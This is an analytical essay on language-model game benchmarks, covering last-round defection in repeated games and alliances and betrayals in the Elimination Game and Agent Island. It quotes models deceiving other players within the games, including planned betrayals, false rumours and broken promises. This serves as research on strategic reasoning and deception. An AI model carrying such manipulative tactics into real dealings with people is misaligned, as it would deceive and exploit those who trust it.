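| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
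| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Both Gemini models defected in the last round of every game, and GPT-4.1 did so in all but one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no last-round effect. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, so its cooperation could hardly fall in the last one. For comparison, Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%.

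The larger models in the table faced only scripted opponents, some of which defected from the start. Across all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its 57% in the last round is therefore what one would expect if it kept repaying each opponent in kind regardless of the round number, and is probably not a sign of indecision.

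Affonso suggests that these Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and points out that they still cited fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning in the last round. But he accepts that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. In a voting bloc, a model that values cooperation for its own sake should stay loyal even after someone explains that loyalty will make it lose the game, while a model that hasn't looked ahead might change its mind.

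Gemini 3 Pro's record doesn't establish that it used full backward induction. Its cooperation rate was 54.1% in both round 8 and round 9, so there was no sign of unravelling before the last round. Against tit-for-tat, the best strategy is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points, compared with 30 for defecting from the ninth round. Affonso compares the pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that Gemini looked one round ahead and found that nobody could retaliate. Distinguishing these explanations would require opponents that also expect a last-round defection and try to defect first, but Affonso ran matches between models only for the 16 mostly smaller and cheaper ones.

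*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) provides a small hint of earlier unravelling. Two agents each picked a number, and a higher number reduced the other's profit. Their joint profit was highest when each picked 3.75. One agent moved up to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25, exactly its best response, in the last round. One would expect this gradual pattern from a player who looks two rounds ahead, but it comes from a single illustrated game.

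Affonso's set of games also included the centipede game, which resembles an alliance more closely in one respect because a partner who loses out never gets another turn. People are bad at following the theory, which predicts that players will stop at once. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) recounts that McKelvey and Palfrey's first experiment, in 1992, already contradicted this prediction. Affonso compared three pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. In all three pairs, reasoning raised the score for strategic depth, which combined results from centipede and number-guessing games. So some failures to look ahead may come from answering too quickly.

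### Calculation or a remembered rule?

The prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games in social science, and "defect in the last round" is a standard textbook answer, so a model could repeat it without working anything out.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether language models reason back from the last round or recall how people play, using Qwen 2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba. Four players repeatedly divided 20 tokens between themselves and a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 to every player, so a selfish player would keep everything. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as theory predicts. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, they didn't contribute less in it. Teo concludes that the models recognised the type of game and recalled how people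 play it, without reasoning back from the end. The paper is a draft by an independent researcher and covers only one family of models, so it can't establish how newer models behave.

A more recent group experiment found the opposite behaviour, though its cause is similarly uncertain. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), copies of the same model paid into a common pool for ten rounds, with a target of 120 units. Qwen3-235B almost always paid 2 units in each round up to round 9 and nothing in round 10. Its groups nearly always finished just short of the target, which all of them would have reached by repeating their round 9 payments. This looks like a habit of stopping in the last round, although not paying can be sensible when missing the target carries little risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 also stopped paying in round 10, but mostly when the pool had already reached the target, so it seems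 to have checked the total. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, sometimes missed the target even when doing so was risky, and in every such game its group had been on pace until the last round.

Sustained cooperation is just as easy to misread. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared cooperation rates of 89–95% through round 15 with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. The second version withdrew the comparison because the prompts had never told the models when the game would end.

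### From two players to a voting bloc

These results give some reason to expect last-minute betrayals from certain models, but it would be risky to predict a particular model's votes from them because behaviour changes a great deal between versions. In Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A bloc of different companies' models may therefore contain one member that keeps returning cooperation and another that defects at the last safe moment.

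Voting also makes betrayal depend on other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player can defect alone and be sure of gaining 2 points on a cooperating partner. When four players are left in an elimination game, a bloc member usually needs a second vote to remove an ally. A model may look ahead but stay loyal because it can't find anyone to join it, or it may betray an ally without looking ahead because an outsider persuaded it to. Voting records are therefore weaker evidence of foresight than a defection in round 10.

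Promises matter too. Affonso's players and those of Payne and Alloui-Cros could not talk to each other, so defecting broke no agreement, as it would in a bloc. A model that avoids lying might keep a pact even if it would have defected in a silent game. An overly agreeable model might make so many promises that it has to break some, as GPT-4 seems to have done in the University of Pennsylvania's games.

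The biggest difference between a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an elimination game is the jury. Nobody can retaliate against a defection in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, but a betrayed ally on a jury still can. If Gemini 3 Pro defects only when nobody can retaliate, then with three players left it could have good reason to stay loyal in a game with a jury and to turn on the same ally in a game without one.

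## The Elimination Game: blocs among eight models

The Elimination Game has votes and a jury, which the repeated games lacked, and it lets players talk, which most of the repeated games did not. Lech Mazur, a developer who publishes as lechmazur, released it in early 2025 as a benchmark of how well language models read other players, plan and deceive. Eight models play each game, in seats labelled P1 to P8. Each model can see all public statements and its own private conversations.

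### Rules that help or hurt a bloc

Each round opens with a public statement of up to 80 words from every player. The players then rank one another as partners for private talk, pair off, and have three exchanges with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words. If each player sends one message per exchange, each has at most 150 words for private talk in a round, which leaves little room for a pact with conditions.

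The models learned to use the ranking. In one private message that lechmazur quotes, DeepSeek R1 confirmed a vote with an ally and told the ally to rank P6 first, presumably to get P6 into a conversation before the vote. Talking in pairs is awkward for a bloc of three because when two allies talk to each other, the third has to talk to an outsider or to nobody. The three can take turns if the pairs change between exchanges. Otherwise, one member spends the round listening to an outsider's offers, or hears nothing about what the other two are planning.

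The ballot is secret, but the players seem to learn how many votes each of them received. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before it answers (called "Thinking" below) noted that it had received four votes so far. In another game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet expected P2 to leave, saw P3 leave instead, and concluded that P7 might have switched sides. So a player that betrays its allies can't rely on the secret ballot for protection, even when more than one ally could have cast the vote.

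If the vote is tied, the tied players make short statements and there is a second vote. If that is tied too, the tied player who has received the most votes over the whole game leaves. Chance decides only if those totals are also equal.

This order of tie-breaks protects a bloc that has been in control, because outsiders have probably received more votes against them over the game than its members have. As on *Survivor*, which has a similar rule, a member who defects with four players left therefore gains little by forcing a tie, unless another ally switches in the second vote.

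The totals matter again when three players are left. If each receives one vote and nobody changes their vote, the player who has been targeted most often is eliminated, so that player most needs a deal.

After six eliminations, the six jurors vote to eliminate one of the two finalists, and the other wins.

### About 1,200 games with models from early 2025

By 9 March 2025, when lechmazur added Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the ranking covered 24 models. Together they had made 9,793 appearances, which amounts to roughly 1,200 games of eight models each, compared with the 61 games Thudium and colleagues had run.

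The ranking uses TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating players in games with more than two sides. It gives each player an estimated skill and a margin of uncertainty. The table shows seven of the 24 models.

| Rank | Model | Games | Rating | Average finishing place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 Preview (OpenAI) | 306 | 6.68 ± 0.28 | 3.7 |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking (Anthropic) | 273 | 6.66 ± 0.30 | 3.7 |
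| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 458 | 6.32 ± 0.23 | 3.8 |
| 5 | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 434 | 5.68 ± 0.23 | 4.2 |
| 14 | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 468 | 4.80 ± 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 22 | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 144 | 3.51 ± 0.41 | 5.2 |
| 24 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 459 | 3.22 ± 0.23 | 5.4 |

The last column is calculated from the points lechmazur lists. These are all multiples of 1/7, which fits a scale of 1 point for first place, 6/7 for second, and so on down to 0 for eighth. An average player would finish in place 4.5. The best and worst models are less than two places apart, and the top two are practically tied.

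Because players earn points for their finishing place, this ranking mostly measures survival. A player who takes a strong ally to the final and loses scores only one seventh of a point less than the winner. A player who attempts a betrayal, fails and leaves in fourth place scores three sevenths less. Loyalty is therefore much less of a disadvantage than in the earlier calculations, which assumed that only winning counts. Nothing in the rules lechmazur published indicates that players were told about the points, though, so the scoring may not have affected how they played.

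The ranking is out of date, since all 24 models are far behind those of late 2026. Mazur continued the project after March 2025. *A Game of Bots* (2025), a blog post of 12 April, quotes messages from a version of ChatGPT-4o dated 27 March. SourcePulse's *elimination_game*, an undated listing, describes the project as ten months old with a change four days earlier, which would put the change around the end of 2025. Murphy's *Agent Island* is the better source for results from newer models, but the older logs are still useful for seeing how alliances form and break up.

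Mazur also ran a version with only public statements, so the models could not make secret pacts. Comparing the two versions could show how much private talk contributes to blocs, but the published result is another ranking of models, with no count of blocs or betrayals.

### A loose measure of betrayal

For each model, lechmazur charts a "buddy betrayal" rate, which is how often the model votes against someone it has talked to in private. A second chart shows how often a model's private conversation partners vote against it.

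A "buddy" in this sense need not be an ally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once told another player that it had an alliance with P1 and that "you're not part of it". If Claude had voted against that player, the vote would have counted as a betrayal, although Claude had promised nothing. Mistral Large 2 went further. Apparently with three players left, it proposed to P7 that Mistral and P6 should vote P7 out, and added "Sorry, P7."

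The measure can also miss a broken promise to a chat partner from an earlier round if it counts only partners from the current one. The description, "any private chat partner", leaves this unclear.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have promised each other places in the final three, after which they will compete openly. Dee and Eli are outsiders. In earlier rounds, the three allies all talked to each other but never to Dee or Eli, who talked only to each other. Pairs now stay the same throughout a round.

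| Players left | Who talks in private | Votes | Broken promises | Votes against a partner from this round | Votes against a partner from any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ana and Dee; Ben and Cal | Ana, Ben and Cal for Dee; Dee for Ana; Eli for Ben | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Ana and Eli; Ben and Cal | Ana and Ben for Eli; Cal and Eli for Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben for Cal; Cal for Ben | 0 | 0 | 3 |

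With four players left, the vote ties 2–2, and so does the second vote. Eli leaves, having received more votes over the game than the other tied player. The only broken promise in the twelve votes is Cal's vote against Ana.

Counting only votes against partners from the current round gives four betrayals but misses Cal's, because Cal had talked only to Ben that round. Counting votes against earlier partners as well includes Cal's betrayal, but also seven votes that broke no promise. The game's betrayal rate is therefore 8%, 33% or 67%, depending on the definition. Under the broadest definition, the rate reaches 100% with three players left, even though all three are competing openly, as they had agreed to do.

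### How often would a random vote hit a partner?

Both of Mazur's charts combine all the rounds, so they can't show whether betrayal becomes more common towards the end. Even a chart that separated the rounds would need a baseline, because a player with fewer players to choose from is more likely to vote against a partner by chance.

With $n$ players left, each voter has $n-1$ possible targets. If a voter has talked to $c$ of them and picks a target at random, the chance of hitting a partner is

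$$\frac{c}{n-1}.$$

| Players left | One partner | Two partners | Three partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| 7 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | – |

A player who votes at random and has one partner per round would vote against that partner one time in seven with eight players left and one time in two with three left. Its record would therefore appear to show a steady loss of loyalty. When three players are left, one who has talked to both of the others has to vote against a partner, however loyal it is.

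The baseline also affects comparisons between models. A player eliminated at the first vote has voted only once, with seven possible targets, so random voting gives a betrayal rate of 14%. For a player who lasts until the final and votes in all six rounds, the average is 27%. Models that survive longer will therefore tend to have higher betrayal rates even if they behave identically in each round. GPT-4.5 finished almost two places above Gemini 2.0 Flash on average, so their betrayal rates aren't directly comparable.

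A rate well below the baseline in a given round would suggest that private talk protects a partner. This would be expected early on, since players choose whom to talk to and have plenty of other targets. If blocs come under strain as the outsiders run out, the rate should then climb towards the baseline or past it, which would require it to rise faster than the baseline in the table.

The game logs record who voted for whom, so anyone with the logs could make this comparison. A hundred games would provide 400 votes cast with four players left. If each voter had one partner and voted at random, about 33% of those votes would be against a partner, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points (a little more in practice, because votes in the same game are related). A sample of that size would be enough to detect a ten-point change. Counting broken promises would take more work, because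 someone would have to read the messages and decide which were promises.

### How alliances come apart in the logs

lechmazur published quotations from the logs that show what models wrote when alliances were under strain. The heading, "Sample Entertaining Emergent Text", suggests they were chosen because they were entertaining, so they can show that something happened at least once but not how often. Most have no round number, and readers usually have to guess from the message how many players were left. The quotations also generally leave out what the sender did afterwards.

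*A Game of Bots* selected its examples even more heavily. It drew 100 messages at random and asked a language model for the three scariest, and its author preferred DeepSeek's choices to those of other models. In one message, which it calls "psychological warfare", ChatGPT-4o suggests asking P1 whether anyone seems too comfortable. *Elimination Game*, an interactive viewer for the same logs, sorts quotations into twelve kinds of "scary" behaviour. It also links each quotation to its place in the game and draws the alliances and votes, so readers can check what came before and after.

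Some of the quotations closely match the theory's main example, in which two allies hide a final-two pact from a third. DeepSeek R1 told an ally that P6 had agreed to vote for P3, that they would be in the final three once P3 was gone, and that they should "keep P6 trusting until we pivot." P6 was in Cal's position, helping two allies remove the last outsider while they planned to remove P6 next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking similarly told one partner that it would prefer the two of them in the final, and suggested working with P2 without mentioning this.

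DeepSeek's message is good evidence that it planned at least one vote ahead, but weaker evidence of a betrayal, since DeepSeek might have changed its mind or lost the chance. The models could reread their private messages in the next round, which would help them keep to such a plan. From March 2025, some games also included versions of models that could take notes.

In the logs, players also use the counting argument to persuade each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking argued that an alliance of four would inevitably break up as the eliminations continued, because "Someone must be fourth in that hierarchy." A member who believes this and expects to be fourth should defect when seven players are left, because joining the three outsiders then makes a 4–3 majority. With six left, defecting could only force a 3–3 tie, which the vote totals would probably settle in the bloc's favour. Gemini 2.0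 Flash Thinking may have found out too late that it was fourth. It reminded P1 that they had been in an alliance of four since the first round and pleaded that eliminating it would weaken the group.

**Offers from outsiders.** An outsider can point out the same danger to a member of the bloc. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking told P4, who was allied with P5 and P8, that "someone becomes expendable once I'm gone", and asked whether P4 was sure it would be someone else. P4 had good reason to worry. But Claude seems to have been the last outsider, so there were probably four players left, and P4's vote could only have produced a tie. If the second vote was also tied, Claude would probably have been eliminated on the totals. The offer would have been much more useful one round earlier, when another outsider was still in the game.

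GPT-4o replied to a proposed vote with a request for assurance that agreeing would not make it the next target. Such offers are hard to close because no player in this game can give a binding assurance. The best an outsider can do is point to a shared interest that will still exist after the vote.

When two pairs face each other with four players left, neither side can win a vote without a defector. OpenAI's o1 seems to have understood this. It observed that its side had nobody left to recruit and proposed turning P5 and P8 against each other by hinting that one might betray the other.

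Claude 3.7 Sonnet warned P5 that P6 had just offered to take Claude to the final and eliminate P5. It concluded that P6 was "playing both of us". P6 may have promised the final to both players, or the double promise may have been only a rumour.

The quotation could also be a lie by Claude. In another message, o1 suggested telling each of two players that the other was "forging a separate final plan", and called this a rumour. P5 had no way to check what P6 had said in a private conversation. A false warning could still have broken the alliance, because an ally who expects to be dropped has a reason to defect first. The quotation alone isn't enough to establish who told the truth in a particular game, but this can be checked in the logs.

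In theory, the two weaker of the last three players will remove whoever the jury likes best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar reason for dropping P8, its closest ally all game, saying P8 was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". DeepSeek R1 urged a partner to help remove P2 because P2 would appeal more to the jury than either of them. Both models compared possible finals, which takes more thought than finding someone annoying or suspicious.

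Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a different argument on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a message quoted in *A Game of Bots*. It asked for help against P7, an ally of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and claimed that the vote would change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's story "from loyal partner to strategic mastermind". The betrayal would supposedly win jury votes. If jurors did reward betrayal, there would be no jury penalty to hold a bloc together. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed the vote, so it had a reason to make the argument whether or not it was true.

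**Trading votes for credit.** Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to win one player's vote by promising that its closing statement to the jury would present that player as the mastermind behind P7's removal. In another message, it offered its own vote in return for the same kind of credit. The earlier analysis left out bargains like these. They are weak because, if both players reach the final, keeping the promise means campaigning for an opponent.

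Some alliances broke up for reasons that had little to do with the approaching end of the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned an ally who kept getting confused, even after corrections. A confused player should be easy to beat in front of a jury, but as an ally may vote for someone who has already been eliminated. In several messages, Claude models also complained that another player had obtained copies of private conversations. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet blamed P1 for passing messages to P5.

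These failures could end a bloc while many outsiders are still in the game. They may be less common among newer models, which keep track of long conversations better. If so, newer models' blocs would more often last until they break up over who reaches the final.

Some alliances held, though a list chosen for entertainment probably includes too few of them, because loyalty is duller to read about than betrayal. Gemini 2.0 Pro turned down a late offer from P5, said it suspected a trap and stayed with P4 and P7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet congratulated P8 on reaching the final three "as planned". If they had only planned to reach the final three together, voting against each other in the next round would not have broken their agreement.

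### The reasons the models gave for their votes

Each voter also gives the host a brief reason. lechmazur published summaries of these reasons for a few models, and three of the summaries cover votes against private-chat partners. MiniMax-Text-01 described its victims as too influential, too unpredictable or actively working against it. Llama 3.1 405B mostly cited the threat of strong alliances and its own wish to control the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar reasons, but its summary was the only one of the three to mention a partner's chances of winning the final.

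The other two may still have thought about the final often, because a summary of all the rounds together could easily omit a reason that appears mainly in the last two rounds. A full game has 33 elimination votes, and the players cast 26 of them with five or more players left. If everyone had one partner per round and voted at random, only 37% of the votes against partners would fall in the endgame.

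Players also give much the same reasons for a vote whether or not the target was a partner. In the first round, when they had almost no evidence about each other, players voted out Llama 3.3 70B for trying to form alliances early and for being vague or opportunistic. They voted out Gemini 2.0 Flash as unpredictable and a long-term threat. "Strategic threat" may be what these models write whenever a host asks them to justify a vote in this kind of game.

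Llama 3.3 70B voted against P4 because their private talks, though useful, had taught P4 how Llama was thinking. If other models reason like this, private talk can make someone a target as well as an ally, and models might vote against partners more often than the random baseline in early rounds too. A high betrayal rate would then be weak evidence that the game was near its end.

Outsiders can also destroy a bloc before its members have to choose between each other. Other players said they wanted to remove Gemini 2.0 Flash because its close partnership with another player looked like a voting bloc. No member voted against another, so this isn't a collapse as defined here, but it affects any study of timing because the blocs that last until the endgame will tend to be those that stayed hidden or had enough votes to survive being noticed. These blocs may be better coordinated than average,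 so the rate at which they break can't be applied to all the alliances models make in the first round.

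## Agent Island: a published game in which three allies became two

A sample game from *Agent Island* shows one alliance more fully than Mazur's published quotations, which come from many games. Two players make a promise in the first round, a group of three forms around it, and two of the three later vote out the other. Murphy released the benchmark in May 2026 as a working paper of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the logs of 999 games among 49 models.

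### Rules and ranking

Seven players start the game under random four-letter labels, such as XTFR, that don't reveal which model is which. Each round begins with private conversations, which the players call sidebars. Every player then makes a public pitch for staying in the game and casts a secret vote with a written explanation. The player with the most votes leaves, and a random draw settles ties. After five rounds, the five eliminated players act as jurors and choose between the two finalists. Murphy estimates that jurors favour finalists from their own company by 8.3 percentage points, despite the random labels.

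The random draw makes deserting with four players left more attractive than it was in Mazur's game, where a tie would usually remove the outsider.

An earlier version of the game, which Murphy described in a funding proposal from early 2026, had no private conversations, so any pact would have had to form in front of everyone. It had five players and three elimination rounds, and players pitched in random order and could read the pitches before their own. Murphy built the software from separate phases so that researchers could add private talk or contests without rewriting the rest. A five-player game with leading models cost about $0.67, while each game Thudium and colleagues ran with GPT-4 cost about $350. Longer games with private talk will cost more, but researchers can now afford to rerun one hundreds of times.

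The ranking uses a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each language model a positive skill number. The chance that one language model finishes ahead of another is its skill number divided by the sum of both. Murphy estimates these numbers from the game results with Bayesian methods, which also give a range of plausible values for each.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. By these estimates, GPT-5.5 would finish ahead of GPT-5.2 about 64% of the time, and ahead of a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 about 96% of the time. (An earlier version of R1 had come fifth in Mazur's ranking.) The gap between the top two could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 4.61, so GPT-5.5 was very likely the better player, but by an uncertain margin. The ranking doesn't cover models released after May 2026.

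The score measures a model's skill as if it didn't depend on who else is playing. So it can't distinguish a model that wins by finding a reliable ally from one that would win whoever the other players were. To tell them apart, we need to look at the games themselves.

### The votes in the sample game

The full log of the sample game is about 221,000 characters long. The paper's appendix prints a small part of it: the opening conversation between XTFR and ZJLW, the pitches and ballots with five players left, and the finalists' closing speeches. The appendix omits the models' names.

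The only source for the other votes is what players later told each other. The appendix prints the votes that are unmarked in the table. "Reported" means the voter later claimed the vote, and "inferred" means it follows from the other entries.

| Voter | 7 players left | 6 left | 5 left | 4 left | 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTFR | WGWF (reported) | QSZX (reported) | QSZX | FDDZ (reported) | ZJLW (reported) |
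| PXBB | FDDZ (reported) | QSZX (reported) | QSZX | FDDZ (reported) | ZJLW (reported) |
| ZJLW | WGWF (reported) | HQKM (reported) | QSZX | unknown | XTFR or PXBB (inferred) |
| FDDZ | unknown | HQKM (inferred) | ZJLW | unknown | (on the jury) |
| QSZX | HQKM (reported) | HQKM (reported) | XTFR | (on the jury) | (on the jury) |
| HQKM | unknown | QSZX (inferred) | (on the jury) | (on the jury) | (on the jury) |
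| WGWF | unknown | (on the jury) | (on the jury) | (on the jury) | (on the jury) |
| Result | WGWF leaves (inferred) | HQKM leaves after a 3–3 tie (inferred) | QSZX leaves, 3–1–1 | FDDZ leaves (inferred) | ZJLW leaves, 2–1 (inferred) |

PXBB then beat XTFR in the final. The appendix gives the winner but not the jurors' votes.

If all six votes were valid, QSZX and HQKM tied at three each with six players left, and the random draw saved QSZX. QSZX mentioned having received three votes in that round, but HQKM was eliminated, so HQKM must have received at least three too. XTFR and PXBB reported voting for QSZX, while ZJLW and QSZX reported voting for HQKM. HQKM presumably couldn't vote for itself, so its vote was the third against QSZX, and FDDZ's was the third against HQKM.

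One round later, FDDZ explained its ballot by wrongly claiming that ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB had cast the three votes against QSZX. ZJLW had voted the same way as FDDZ and QSZX. If ZJLW had voted against QSZX instead, HQKM could have received at most two votes, and QSZX would have been eliminated.

The mistake came at a bad time for FDDZ because, with five players left, one deserter from a bloc of three can give the outsiders a 3–2 majority, and ZJLW had just voted differently from both XTFR and PXBB. FDDZ approached ZJLW privately and found it friendly, but did not get a no-vote agreement. It then voted to eliminate ZJLW, calling it the "connective tissue" of the opposing bloc. ZJLW joined XTFR and PXBB in voting out QSZX, and they dropped ZJLW two rounds later. If ZJLW expected to be dropped, it would have done better to join the outsiders, but nothing in the published text suggests that it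 expected this.

The vote with four players left is harder to reconstruct without the full log. XTFR and PXBB both voted for FDDZ. If ZJLW did too, FDDZ lost 3–1. If ZJLW joined FDDZ against one of the others, the vote tied 2–2 and FDDZ lost the draw. ZJLW may therefore have tried to leave the group one round too late.

### Who had promised what

ZJLW proposed the first pact before anyone had made a public pitch. XTFR agreed that the two would not vote for each other in that round and would both vote for whoever gave the weakest pitch. The pact fits the definition of a voting bloc, although it named no target and lasted only one round.

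By the time five players were left, promises linked almost everyone:

| Pair | Agreement, as the players described it | Later vote against the partner |
|---|---|---|
| XTFR and ZJLW | No-vote promise in the first round, renewed with exceptions at five players | XTFR votes for ZJLW at three players |
| XTFR and PXBB | No-vote promise with exceptions, renewed at five players | None known |
| ZJLW and PXBB | Unclear: ZJLW refers to "guardrails (like with XTFR/PXBB)" | PXBB votes for ZJLW at three players |
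| QSZX and FDDZ | No-vote promise since the first round | None known |
| QSZX and PXBB | QSZX reports a mutual no-vote promise made at five players | PXBB votes for QSZX in the same round |
| FDDZ and PXBB | FDDZ reports a no-vote understanding from the round before, and is unsure whether it still holds | PXBB votes for FDDZ at four players |

XTFR had a confirmed agreement with each of the other two, which suggests that XTFR was at the centre of the group, although FDDZ put ZJLW there. ZJLW and PXBB had no confirmed agreement with each other, so the group may have been two pairs that shared XTFR. XTFR and PXBB were the pair that voted together most often, including in every round from six players onwards, and they reached the final.

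When five players were left, PXBB had promises with at least three of its four opponents. If it also had one with ZJLW, any vote it cast would have been against a player it had agreed to spare. PXBB said it had made "guardrail" pacts with several players, which were "not a voting bloc". QSZX seems to have understood its pact as a firm promise. It cited the agreement as its reason for not voting to remove PXBB, in the same round that PXBB voted to remove it.

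By QSZX's account, PXBB betrayed an ally while two players outside the group of three were still in the game. Under the counting argument, nobody had to break a promise to an ally at that point. PXBB broke this one because it had made too many promises, much as GPT-4 did when Thudium and colleagues' agents allied with everyone they met.

### Promises with exceptions

XTFR said its promises not to vote against ZJLW and PXBB would not protect a partner who showed "disqualifying behavior", which it listed as evasion, contradiction and chaos. ZJLW described the same sort of exception in its own pitch.

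The voter alone decides whether a partner has been evasive. It does so after the pitches and just before a secret ballot, so the partner cannot object. The voter can overlook a vague pitch to keep the alliance, or it can find grounds to vote against the partner, because most speeches by a language model contain something that could pass for evasion.

A promise with these exceptions is easier to give but protects the other player less. XTFR had promised only not to vote for ZJLW without an excuse. That may still have helped ZJLW early in the game, when XTFR had other targets and no reason to look for an excuse. The promise gave ZJLW the least protection with three players left, when ZJLW needed it most.

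The exceptions also helped the players talk about their pacts openly. In Mazur's game, models mostly hid their alliances, and outsiders tried to break up any partnership they noticed. XTFR, ZJLW and PXBB all mentioned their pacts in public and presented them as a sensible precaution that left each player free to vote on merit. QSZX and FDDZ weren't persuaded, but they were outnumbered three to two.

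XTFR and PXBB went further and agreed on what would count as a reason to vote against someone. PXBB told everyone that their agreed "trigger" was a player dwelling on who had disclosed which partnerships while neglecting concrete standards, which it called a serious warning sign. XTFR announced nearly the same test in its pitch. XTFR had voted against QSZX in the previous round and given QSZX's focus on alliances as the reason, so the test pointed to QSZX without naming it.

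QSZX then pointed out that XTFR and PXBB were using almost identical language, and argued that they must be coordinating. Under the agreed test, making this accusation was itself the offence, so the rule protected the group by punishing anyone who drew attention to it. All three members of the group cited the accusation in their ballots.

PXBB had admitted agreeing on the trigger, so QSZX was right about the coordination. But matching phrases are usually weak evidence of coordination in these games, because two players may be the same model or a later speaker may have copied an earlier pitch. For example, the word "auditable" appears in four of the five pitches, including QSZX's own.

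The reasons for removing ZJLW were different. XTFR told the jury that, despite its strong ties with ZJLW, it had judged ZJLW's last pitch "slightly less operational" than PXBB's. PXBB said that ZJLW's standard for the final three was more circular than XTFR's and did more to promote ZJLW. Neither accused ZJLW of evasion, contradiction or chaos. Instead, each compared ZJLW with the other ally, and someone has to lose a comparison even if every player has avoided those faults.

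With three players left, XTFR had promised to spare both of the others. Comparing their pitches was convenient because XTFR could always use the worse one as an excuse for breaking a promise. If each pitch independently had a 10% chance of being bad enough to meet the original exception, there would be an 81% chance that neither met it, and XTFR would then have to break a promise without an excuse.

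So by XTFR's own account, its vote against ZJLW fell outside the exception it had announced. That vote was a betrayal if the promise was still in force, which is uncertain. The players first made the promise for one round and renewed it with five left, but the appendix doesn't show whether they renewed it again. PXBB's vote was a betrayal only if PXBB had also promised to spare ZJLW.

ZJLW might have been less angry than an ally whose partner had broken an unconditional promise, because it had accepted the exceptions and praised them in public. If language models on a jury reason this way, exceptions could reduce the jury's penalty for breaking a pact and make pacts easier to break at the end. This game can't test that, because both finalists voted against ZJLW and neither had a cleaner record than the other.

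### Was ZJLW a jury threat?

PXBB told the jury that it hadn't voted "based on 'jury threat' talk". The remark suggests that somebody had raised the subject before the last elimination vote. If ZJLW was the jury's favourite, XTFR and PXBB's votes fit the backward induction prediction that the two weaker players will remove the strongest.

But the theory would fit no matter who was voted out. If XTFR and ZJLW had voted out PXBB, we could have concluded that PXBB was the favourite. To test the prediction, we need an estimate of the jury's preferences that doesn't depend on the vote the theory is meant to explain.

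The voting record gives a crude estimate of each ally's chances with the jury. Four players were already on the jury. PXBB had voted against two of them, XTFR against three and ZJLW against at least three. If jurors resent those who voted against them, PXBB was the strongest finalist of the three, and XTFR and ZJLW should have removed it. XTFR instead took PXBB to the final and lost. This is slight evidence that XTFR failed to look ahead or misjudged the jury. That inference may be wrong, because the ballots were secret and jurors might care more about a good closing speech than an old vote.

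PXBB's denial is weak evidence of its motive. It was speaking to a jury that included ZJLW, and it could have lost votes by admitting that it had removed a dangerous rival. A player in that position would have said it applied a rule whether it sincerely had or had wanted an easier opponent.

The ballot explanations should be better evidence, since the players wrote them when they voted, before the campaign for the jury. Some are frank about strategy. With five players left, FDDZ listed its alliances, compared three possible targets and chose the one whose removal would hurt the opposing bloc most. In the same round, XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW mostly judged pitches. Yet they all chose the same target, and XTFR noted in passing that it had seen nothing disqualifying from its two no-vote partners, so it may have considered the alliance before the pitches.

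An experiment could give better evidence than either kind of statement. Researchers could rerun the game many times from the last elimination vote, keeping the earlier messages but telling the players that a coin toss would choose the winner. XTFR and PXBB would then have no reason to fear a popular opponent. If they voted against ZJLW just as often, jury threat was probably not their motive. In another set of reruns, researchers could swap ZJLW's and PXBB's pitches, editing them slightly to fit the new speakers. XTFR should vote against whoever has the weaker pitch if it was applying its rule, but should still vote against ZJLW if it preferred PXBB as a partner or an opponent.

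### Counting broken alliances in 999 games

A single game is enough to show that three language models can vote together until the outsiders have gone and then split 2–1, but not to estimate how often this happens. Murphy leaves the question of whether clusters of collaborating models emerge to later work, so Murphy hasn't yet published a count of blocs or betrayals, though one could be made from the public logs.

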